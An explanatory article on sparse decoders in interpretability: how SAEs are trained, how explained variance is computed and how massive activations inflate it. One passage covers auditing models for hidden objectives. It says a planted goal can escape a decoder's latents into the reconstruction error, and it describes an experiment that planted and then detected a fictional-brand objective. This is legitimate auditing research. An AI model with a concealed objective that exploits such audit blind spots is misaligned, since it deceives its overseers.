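# Measuring how much of a neural network's activations sparse decoders explain

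## What is a sparse decoder, and what does it mean for it to explain activations?

A sparse decoder is a learned map that reconstructs a neural network's internal state, at one place and for one input, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use sparse decoders to break these states into parts that a person can name. In practice the sum does not match the state exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. Most claims about what a sparse decoder has revealed depend on the size and contents of that error.

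Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trace sparse dictionary learning, the mathematics behind sparse decoders, to work by Olshausen and Field on natural images. They credit two 2023 papers, by Bricken and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, with showing that the method could extract interpretable directions from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Those papers used small models, but in 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Suites of sparse decoders that cover a whole model have since become common. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse decoders for every layer of two open Qwen3 models.

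### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. An activation is the vector that a layer produces for one token. In a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, an activation has a few thousand numbers, or dimensions.

Each layer of a transformer has two main components: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each component reads a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far.

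The residual stream is a natural place to look, because whatever earlier layers pass to later ones goes through it. Templeton and colleagues chose it partly because, if a network spreads the computation of one concept over several layers, the pieces add up there. In each layer, He and colleagues trained decoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both.

### Why a dictionary needs more directions than dimensions

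Reading an activation one coordinate, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because many neurons respond to unrelated kinds of input. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading account of why this happens is the superposition hypothesis. Suppose that a network represents each feature (a concept or property that it keeps track of) as a direction, and that an activation $x$ is the sum of the directions $v_j$ of the features present, each multiplied by a strength $a_j$. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If the directions have length one, a later layer that reads off feature $i$ by taking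 a dot product gets

$$v_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It stays small as long as few of them are active at once, so a network can store many more features than it has dimensions if each is rarely active. Each feature then contributes to every neuron along whose coordinate its direction has a nonzero component, which would produce the odd mixtures that researchers observe in single neurons.

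Standard methods such as principal component analysis cannot undo this because they find at most as many directions as there are dimensions (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). The alternative is a dictionary that has many more directions than dimensions but allows only a few of them to contribute to any one activation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which the activation on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" might split into directions for "personal pronoun", "indirect object" and "playing sports".

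Superposition is still a hypothesis. Toy networks exhibit it, but Templeton and colleagues describe the theory as useful and largely untested. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also cites evidence that some models represent some concepts nonlinearly. A dictionary of single directions would probably represent such a concept badly, and part of the concept could end up in the error.

### The sparse autoencoder

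The most common sparse decoder is one half of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations collected from the network under study. The SAE's encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with one row per entry, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of constant offsets (a bias), and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that sets most strengths to zero. The decoder then adds up the corresponding directions $d_i$, together with a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ that is the same for every input:

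$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The number of entries $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions. Each entry, with its direction and its strength on a given input, is called a latent. Many authors call latents "features", but latents are part of the decoder, and whether any given latent matches a feature of the network is an open question. The L0 is the average number of latents with nonzero strength on an input. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

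Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on strengths that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. Without some pressure towards sparsity, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. But for a given training method and dictionary size, a sparser code usually means a worse reconstruction, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*.

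A small case shows the parts. Take a network whose activations have three dimensions and an SAE with five latents and no decoder bias. For the activation $x = (3, 2, 1)$, let the encoder's outputs before the nonlinearity be 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, and let the nonlinearity keep only the two largest. The directions of these two latents are $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, so that

$$\hat{x} = 3\,(1, 0, 0) + 2\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3,\ 1.2,\ 1.6),$$

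$$x - \hat{x} = (0,\ 0.8,\ -0.6).$$

The error has a squared length of 1, compared with 14 for the activation. Suppose the third latent has the direction $d_3 = (0, 0.8, -0.6)$. The error points in exactly this direction, so switching that latent on at strength 1 would remove the error, but the reconstruction would then use three active latents instead of two.

### Three ways to make the code sparse

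The earliest SAEs for language models used a ReLU, a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths. This penalty causes a side effect called shrinkage. In the example, with $\lambda = 2$, the two-latent solution has a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 10, for a total loss of 11. Reducing both strengths by one, to 2 and 1, raises the squared error to 3 but cuts the penalty to 6, for a total of 9. The worse reconstruction has the lower loss, though both use the same two latents. An SAE could also avoid the penalty by making its strengths small and its directions long. To prevent this, researchers either fix the length of the directions or, like Templeton and colleagues, multiply each strength by the length of its direction in the penalty.

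*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaces the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. L0 then equals $K$ by construction, and no penalty shrinks the outputs that are kept. But every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of its complexity. The BatchTopK variant selects the largest outputs across a batch of tokens, which fixes only the average number per token.

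JumpReLU, the method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each latent its own learned threshold. Outputs below the threshold become zero and outputs above it pass through unchanged. In the example, any threshold between 1 and 2 on the third latent would switch it off and leave the first two at full strength. JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents directly. This number changes only when a threshold crosses an encoder output, so its gradient is zero everywhere else and provides no signal for ordinary gradient training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the average loss over many inputs would change as the threshold moves, using the encoder outputs that fall in a narrow window around it.

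Other sparse decoders differ from the SAE in what they take as input and what they rebuild. A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input, such as an MLP's output from the vector that enters it. A crosscoder computes one shared set of latent strengths and gives each latent a separate direction for every layer, model or training checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's weights) whose activations it rebuilds.

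### Activation equals reconstruction plus error

For an SAE, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the relation between the explained and unexplained parts as

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. For a transcoder, the same identity holds with the component's true output in place of $x$.

The identity is true by definition, so it implies nothing about the decoder's quality. A decoder that always outputs zero also satisfies it, with the whole activation as its error. The identity is useful for keeping track of what the decoder misses. Marks and colleagues trace how a network reaches an answer through a graph of latents, and they include the errors as nodes so that the parts still add up to the original network. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) similarly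 expands a residual-stream activation into the latents of every upstream SAE and one error term for each SAE. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* objects that such error nodes contain "everything else", so including them leaves part of the network uninterpreted.

### Three senses of "explain"

A decoder can explain an activation in the sense that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. The usual measure is explained variance, which is one minus the error as a fraction of the activations' variance. Computing it requires only $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The 65% that Templeton and colleagues report is explained variance.

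Closeness counts every direction equally, but a network may depend on some directions more than others. Suppose that the next layer in the numerical example uses only the part of the activation that lies along $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$. That part is 1 for the original activation and 0 for the reconstruction. The error has one fourteenth of the activation's squared length, yet it removes everything the next layer uses. If the next layer did not use that direction, the same error would not affect its output.

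This motivates a second sense, in which a decoder explains an activation if the network behaves the same when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. Researchers test this by splicing, which means running the network with the reconstruction inserted and measuring how much its predictions get worse. The two senses can give different results in real models. Marks and colleagues report that their SAE errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, a small language model, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model on tasks that required matching a verb to its subject. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that a larger L0 barely changed explained variance but generally improved the spliced model's predictions.

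In the most ambitious sense, a decoder explains activations if it has found the features the network uses. Good reconstruction cannot establish this. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely large dictionary with one latent for every possible activation. This dictionary is only a list of the activations, but it rebuilds each one perfectly with a single active latent, so replacing the activations with their reconstructions would not change the network's behaviour.

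The problem also arises at realistic sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ in the example were real features that always appeared in the ratio 3 to 2, one latent along $(3, 1.2, 1.6)$ would reconstruct both, and a penalty on the number of active latents would favour it over the correct pair. Templeton and colleagues accordingly call their training loss a proxy and say that the true objective is unclear.

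### What an auditor cannot see

The unexplained part matters most to people auditing a network, for instance to check it for a hidden objective. An auditor using a sparse decoder looks at which latents are active and what each one responds to, which covers only $\hat{x}$. Anything in the error has no latent or label, but the intact network still uses it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), who defend SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts in *Position*, concede that a reconstruction carries less information than the activation. They suggest this as one reason why classifiers trained on latents have failed to beat classifiers trained on the activations themselves.

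Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call the unexplained variance "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. It may contain many features. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet has, so failing to find a worrying latent is weak evidence that the network lacks the corresponding feature.

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can contain what an auditor is looking for. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained one shared dictionary on four language models and fitted it to a fifth, in which they had planted a hidden objective such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. They then trained a second dictionary on what the shared one failed to reconstruct, and ranked its latents by how much more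 active they were on text that showed the objective than on control text. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs.

The test was synthetic, and the error came from a dictionary learned from other models. Such a dictionary is bound to miss some of what is peculiar to the fifth model, but an SAE trained on the fifth model itself may not miss the same things. When Wu and Che trained an ordinary SAE on one of the altered models, its best latent for the objective ranked twelfth, so in that case at least part of the planted objective was in the latents rather than the error.

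## How is explained variance calculated, and when does it mislead?

Explained variance compares a decoder's error with the error of a very simple guess, which is to output the average activation for every token. For the activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of $N$ tokens, with mean $\bar{x}$ and reconstructions $\hat{x}_t$, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_{t} \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_{t} \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

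and explained variance is one minus this. A perfect decoder has an FVU of 0, and a decoder that always outputs the mean has an FVU of 1. Anything worse than the mean has an FVU above 1 and so a negative explained variance. Some papers, such as *Mind the Tail* (2026), call the same ratio normalized mean squared error.

The ratio is easier to compare across layers than the raw squared error, which depends on how long the activations are. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, an early post on this problem, plots activation lengths in GPT-2 small and finds that both their average and spread differ between layers. The same squared error could therefore be large at one layer and negligible at another.

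Explained variance is also a low-noise measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the metrics in SAEBench, a standard suite of tests for SAEs. For each metric, it divides the spread between different SAEs' average scores by the random fluctuation of a single SAE's score during training. In a panel of four SAEs, this ratio was 14.2 for both explained variance and mean squared error, the highest in the suite. However, researchers calculate explained variance in different ways, so scores from different papers are not necessarily comparable.

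### Choices that change the number

The denominator above uses activations with their mean subtracted. Without that step the denominator is larger, because the average squared length of the activations equals their variance plus the squared length of their mean. If the variance and the squared length of the mean are equal, failing to subtract the mean turns an FVU of 20% into 10%. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, corrected this omission in an experiment on Pythia-70M, in which he replaced each activation with the centre of one of 4,096 clusters. The correction lowered explained variance from 88.9% to 85.7% at one layer and from 80.4% to 72.0% at the next.

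*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar variant of the numerator, the variance of the error instead of its average squared length. This ignores any error that is the same for every token, so a decoder whose reconstructions were all wrong by one fixed vector would get a perfect score. This probably matters little for an SAE on its own training data, since the decoder bias can correct a constant error. It could matter more for a decoder moved to a different model or a different kind of text.

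Heimersheim found a larger discrepancy in how people average over tokens. The formula above pools the tokens: it adds up all the errors, adds up all the squared distances from the mean, and divides once. The SAEBench scores with which he compared his own came from a different formula, which takes a ratio for each token and then averages the ratios:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{per token}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \frac{\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

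Pooled and per-token explained variance can differ widely when a few tokens lie much further from the mean than the others. Suppose 99 of 100 tokens each have a squared distance from the mean of 4 and a squared error of 0.8, while the last has a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 8. The pooled FVU is 87.2 divided by 10,396, or 0.8%, so the decoder explains 99.2% of the variance. The per-token FVU averages 19.8%, so by that formula the same decoder explains 80.2%.

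The term "explained variance" properly describes the pooled version. The per-token average is not a fraction of any variance, and a single token very close to the mean can make it very large in magnitude. Heimersheim found that the two versions are roughly proportional within a layer, but that the ratio differs between layers. Either version would therefore usually rank a set of SAEs for one layer in the same order, but comparing a score from one version with a score from the other is meaningless. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists both a current explained variance and a "legacy" one, which it describes as an earlier, incorrect formula, so older published scores need to be interpreted with some care. A further version computes the FVU of each coordinate separately and averages over coordinates, which gives a coordinate with almost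 no variance the same weight as one with a great deal.

Some researchers rescale the activations first. Gao and colleagues center each activation by subtracting the mean of its coordinates, scale it to length one, and calculate the error on the resulting vectors. This weights tokens much more equally than pooling the raw activations does.

Cosine similarity, which many papers report alongside explained variance, is the cosine of the angle between an activation and its reconstruction. It ignores length, so it cannot detect shrinkage. In the earlier example with $x = (3, 2, 1)$ and $\hat{x} = (3, 1.2, 1.6)$, the cosine is 0.96. Halving the reconstruction leaves the cosine at 0.96 but raises the squared error from 1 to 4.25. Some evaluations therefore also report the ratio of the reconstruction's length to the activation's. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference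 Direction* (2026) notes that a few dimensions with high variance can also dominate cosine similarity.

Finally, the score depends on which tokens are counted. SAEBench leaves out padding and the special markers for the beginning and end of a text, and so do studies that use it, such as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). Although these markers are a tiny share of the tokens, in some models the decision to include or exclude them changes the score more than any of the other choices.

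### Massive activations

The reason is that transformers commonly develop massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream on a few tokens. Each massive activation is a single number within an activation vector. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size, and that the main ones in GPT-2 are in dimensions 138, 378 and 447 out of 768. They occur in the same dimensions whatever the input, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that they are nearly constant and occur mostly on the first token or on delimiters. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they appear only in intermediate layers.

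*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer where the first token's vector abruptly grows. After that layer, the vector is almost the same for every text, so these values carry little information about the text, but the network still depends on them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) compares them to constant bias terms and notes that setting even the largest few to zero makes the model collapse. They are probably related to attention. An attention head distributes a total weight of one over the tokens it can read, even if none of them is relevant, and in many models the surplus weight goes to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and attention sinks usually occur together with massive activations.

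A few distant tokens can strongly affect explained variance because variance grows with the square of distance. Suppose that 1% of tokens lie 50 units away from the rest in one fixed direction, and that the variance within each group is 1. The gap between the groups adds $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 50^2 \approx 24.8$ to the variance, which is about 96% of the total.

Real models look much like this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) classed 1.4% of the activations at a middle layer of GPT-2 as unusually long. About 97% of the variance at that layer lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most.

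### Splitting the score along the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan split the FVU into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. Let $v_1$ be a vector of length one along PC1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of any vector is its squared component along $v_1$ plus the squared length of what remains. Apply this to the errors and to the activations' deviations from the mean, and add up over tokens. The total squared error becomes $E_1 + E_\perp$, where $E_1$ is the part along PC1 and $E_\perp$ is the rest, and the total squared deviation becomes $V_1 + V_\perp$ in the same way. Then

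$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{E_1 + E_\perp}{V_1 + V_\perp} = \frac{V_1}{V_1 + V_\perp} \cdot \frac{E_1}{V_1} + \frac{V_\perp}{V_1 + V_\perp} \cdot \frac{E_\perp}{V_\perp}.$$

The fraction $V_1 / (V_1 + V_\perp)$ is PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$. The ratio $E_1 / V_1$ is the FVU along PC1 alone, and $E_\perp / V_\perp$ is the FVU of everything outside PC1, which Delisle and Tan call the content FVU. So

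$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

This is exact for any decoder. In practice the first term nearly vanishes, because training on squared error rewards accuracy along PC1 above all. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

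If $w_1 = 0.97$ and a decoder rebuilds PC1 perfectly but misses 15% of the variance outside it, its total FVU is $0.03 \times 0.15 = 0.0045$, so it explains 99.55% of the variance. This FVU understates the 15% content error by a factor of $1/0.03$, or about 33. A decoder that rebuilt PC1 and output the mean for everything else would still score 97%. Cutting the content error by two thirds, from 15% to 5%, would raise the score only from 99.55% to 99.85%, a gain that a reader could easily dismiss.

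### How much the score understates in real models

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten language models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama-3.1 and two of Gemma-2. They used residual stream activations from the middle layer of each model, collected over 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of at most 128 tokens. The SAEs used TopK with 64 active latents per token and had four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. The table gives the results for nine of the models on 200,000 tokens of held-out text, averaged over three or five training runs.

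| Model | Variance along PC1 | Explained variance | Content variance unexplained | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 98.97% | 14.9% | 14.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
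| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The measured factors agree with $1/(1 - w_1)$ to within 0.2%. More importantly, explained variance ranks the models misleadingly. Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest explained variance in the table but also the worst content error, as its SAEs miss a third of the variance outside PC1. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest explained variance, but its SAEs miss less of the content than those for Qwen, Llama or the two larger Pythia models. Using explained variance to compare how well sparse decoders describe different networks would mostly rank the networks by how much PC1 dominates their activations.

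Despite content errors of 11% to 33%, the SAEs reconstructed content better than principal component analysis (PCA), which describes activations with perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they cover. Delisle and Tan gave PCA 64 components outside PC1, to match the SAE's 64 active latents. In GPT-2, PCA missed 54% of the content variance with the same 64 components for every token and 36% with the best 64 for each token, while the SAE missed 14%. The SAE did better in all nine models, although its margin over PCA with the best components for each token was smaller in Qwen, where the SAE missed 32% and PCA missed 47%. The SAE also had to rebuild PC1 out of its 64 latents, which favours PCA, but it had four times as many directions to choose from.

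Calling the score "content" FVU assumes that PC1 itself contains little worth explaining. Delisle and Tan tested this by replacing each activation's PC1 component with an average. Using the overall average raised GPT-2's next-token loss (its average prediction error) from 3.93 to 4.73. Using the average for the token's position in the text left the loss almost unchanged in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and both Gemma models. In these models PC1 is necessary but carries little that the network uses beyond a token's position, so leaving it out of the score seems right. The case is less clear for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and to 4.44 with the position average. One possible reason is that Qwen also has massive activations on later tokens, in places that depend on the text. For such a model, reporting the FVU along PC1 next to the content FVU would be safer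 than discarding it.

In Pythia-160M, the second principal component does not seem to dominate the content FVU the way PC1 dominates the ordinary FVU. At the first layer where PC1 accounts for more than 90% of the variance, it accounts for 92.7% and the second component accounts for 0.8%, about a ninth of the remainder.

### Why TopK training can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways

Massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns. The simplest way to rebuild a large component along $v_1$ is with one latent that points along $v_1$. But two latents that each point partly along it work equally well if their other parts cancel. Let $u$ be any direction perpendicular to $v_1$, and take the latents $0.8\,v_1 + 0.6\,u$ and $0.8\,v_1 - 0.6\,u$, both of length one. At strength 10 each, they sum to

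$$10\,(0.8\,v_1 + 0.6\,u) + 10\,(0.8\,v_1 - 0.6\,u) = 16\,v_1.$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, and the reconstruction is exactly as good as a single latent's along $v_1$ at strength 16. There are infinitely many such solutions, since $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to $v_1$ and the angle can also vary. TopK limits the number of active latents but does not penalize their strengths. As long as the extra latents fit within the limit of 64, all these solutions reconstruct PC1 at the same loss, and which one training reaches depends on the random initialization.

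The L1 penalty, which TopK replaced, would distinguish the two because it penalizes the sum of strengths. That sum is 20 for the pair and 16 for the single latent. However, the L1 penalty also shrinks the reconstruction.

Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 latents per model, about 1% of those in use, that jointly rebuild PC1 in this way. They call these latents tiles. Different training runs produce different tiles, so runs agree less on the latents whose removal hurts the network most. Removing a tile also does damage that may have little to do with what the latent represents. In the example, removing the first latent leaves $8\,v_1 - 6\,u$, so an error of size 6 appears along $u$, a direction in which the activation had no component.

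In GPT-2, the evidence suggests that the tiles don't cause the content error. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on strengths to TopK, the agreement between runs rose sharply, but the content FVU only fell from 13.94% to 13.87%. In another test, they pointed one latent along PC1 before training. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, but the content FVU worsened from 14.9% to 16.5%. So tiling affects what a researcher finds in the dictionary much more than how much the dictionary leaves out.

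### Training with the dominant direction removed

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy called bypass, which removes PC1 from what the SAE has to reconstruct. They compute $v_1$ once from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains. To get a full reconstruction, they add the original component back to the SAE's output, so the network still receives its massive activations.

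Bypass reduced the content FVU in all nine models, most of all in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it fell by about a third, from 33.0% to 21.8%. The damage to that network's predictions fell by 44%. In the other eight models, the content FVU fell by between 0.8% and 4.9% of its original value. Bypass uses one extra number per token, the PC1 component. When Delisle and Tan removed one latent to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its gain, and the three other models they tested kept between 68% and 80% of theirs.

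Part of the gain comes from freeing up latents on tokens with massive activations. On these tokens, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions at least slightly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for anything else. In Qwen, these tokens were 1.9% of the total but accounted for two thirds of the improvement. In GPT-2, most of the improvement came from ordinary tokens.

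Outside Qwen, massive activations seem to hide the content error from the explained variance score but cause little of that error. Bypass does not fix the score, since Qwen's bypass SAEs explain 99.98% of the total variance but miss more than a fifth of the content. The content FVU is therefore needed however the SAE was trained.

The worse decoder can even have the higher total explained variance. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened activations, rescaled so that the principal components had more nearly equal variance. In Qwen, this lowered the content error by 39% compared with a standard SAE, and the network's predictions degraded less. But the total FVU was 2.4 times as high, because the whitened SAE was less accurate along PC1.

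### Where the understatement is small

The factor $1/(1 - w_1)$ is close to one where no single direction dominates, and the degree of dominance varies with depth. In Pythia-160M, PC1 has 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the second to last. In three copies of the model with random weights, it has about 4% to 5% at every depth, so training produces the dominance. The last layer is often safer than the middle, but not always. PC1's share there drops to 11% in Pythia-1.4B but is still 64% in Pythia-160M.

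Explained variance also depends on which tokens are included. Leaving out the first position cuts the first principal component's (PC1's) share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the share drops this much only if the text starts with the special marker the model was trained with. Without the marker, PC1 still accounts for 91% of the variance after the first position is removed. Removing it also has little effect in Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 still accounts for 99.7%, and in Pythia-1.4B, where it accounts for 92%.

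The Gemma-2 models have the smallest factors in the table, but a score that understates the error three- or fourfold is still misleading. Much of the effect in Gemma-2-2B comes from special tokens. Excluding them and the first position reduces PC1's share from 77% to 15%.

Published dictionaries differ for the same reasons. Delisle and Tan scored several public collections and found that content FVU was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times total FVU in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2. The ratio is low for the OpenAI dictionaries because the activations are rescaled to length one. When they scored the same GPT-2 dictionary on the original activations, the ratio was 10.9 instead of 1.03. In Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection for the Gemma 3 models, the typical ratio was about 2.1. One of its SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma-3-1B leaves 12% of the total variance and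 27% of the content variance unexplained.

Extreme tokens can also make a decoder look worse than it is, as in Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models. Its developers removed activations of extreme length before training, so the SAEs never learned to rebuild them. On all tokens, one SAE for an early layer of Qwen3-8B has a total FVU of 102%, slightly worse than always guessing the mean. Without the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations, its FVU is 24%. For an SAE at a later layer, however, removing the same share of tokens raises the FVU from 23% to 33%.

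Passage length also affects explained variance, because first tokens make up a larger share of shorter passages. Delisle and Tan scored one published SAE for Pythia-160M and found an explained variance of 97.6% on 128-token passages and 88.1% on 2,049-token passages. The content FVU changed little, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

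## How does the explained share depend on sparsity, dictionary size and layer?

Even with the same text and formula, an excellent decoder and a useless one can both have an explained variance of 90%, because the score doesn't account for how many latents the decoder used. For example, a dictionary with two latents for each activation dimension, one for the positive direction and one for the negative, reconstructs every activation perfectly. But it needs about as many active latents as there are dimensions, and it only restates the original numbers. A decoder with no active latents can output only its bias, so it scores at most 0%, which it reaches when the bias equals the mean activation.

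Dictionary size also matters, because a wider dictionary can convey more information at the same L0. Picking one latent can convey up to 14 bits about the activation if the dictionary has 16,384 latents, and about 20 if it has a million. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare the errors of dictionaries of different sizes.

Researchers usually compare decoders by plotting explained variance against L0. Each point is one trained decoder, and a line joins decoders with the same training method and dictionary size. The line normally rises with L0. If one method's line is above another's at every L0, that method reconstructs better at that dictionary size. Comparing two single decoders with different L0s is much less informative, because one that explains 90% with 32 latents and one that explains 93% with 64 could easily be on the same line.

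Matching L0 and dictionary size is not enough to make scores from different papers comparable. The TopK SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2, with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as dimensions, explained 99.56% of the variance. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports 92% with the same two settings, but for a different layer and with passages of 1,024 tokens, compared with at most 128 for Delisle and Tan.

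### A scaling law with a floor

Gao and colleagues measured how the error falls as the dictionary grows. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network, and fitted this formula to the error of SAEs with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k).$$

Here $L$ is the FVU on activations rescaled to length one. With the values that Gao and colleagues obtained for the six constants, the formula becomes

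$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. Doubling the dictionary cuts it by 11% at $k = 32$ and by 14% at $k = 128$. The second term does not contain $n$, so a larger dictionary cannot reduce it. The table shows the formula's values for two dictionary sizes.

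| Active latents | FVU with 131,072 latents | FVU with 16.8 million latents | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

At $k = 32$, making the dictionary 128 times larger removes less than a third of the error, and the constant term makes up two thirds of the remaining error. The formula applies only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

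The constant term is best read as summarizing the trend over dictionary sizes that people can train. It can't be an exact floor on the error at a given $k$, because the infinitely large dictionary discussed earlier has no error at all. Its value is also uncertain. In a separate fit of error against training compute, Gao and colleagues obtained a constant of only 0.09, which is smaller than the joint formula gives for any realistic $k$. But both fits were substantially better with a constant than without one.

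Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which would be much harder to model than sparse features. The error from this noise would fall so slowly as the dictionary grows that it would look constant. Other explanations are possible, depending on what the error contains, which a later section covers.

Larger networks are harder to explain. At $k = 32$, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The number of training tokens needed for convergence also grows with the number of latents $n$, roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4.

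Persistent errors are probably not due to a shortage of distinct training activations. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) found that fresh activations soon stop helping, and that replaying a stored set preserves reconstruction quality while reducing the storage needed by a factor of 8 to 64. These results held for several training methods and for early, middle and late layers of Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models.

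### The law at other layers

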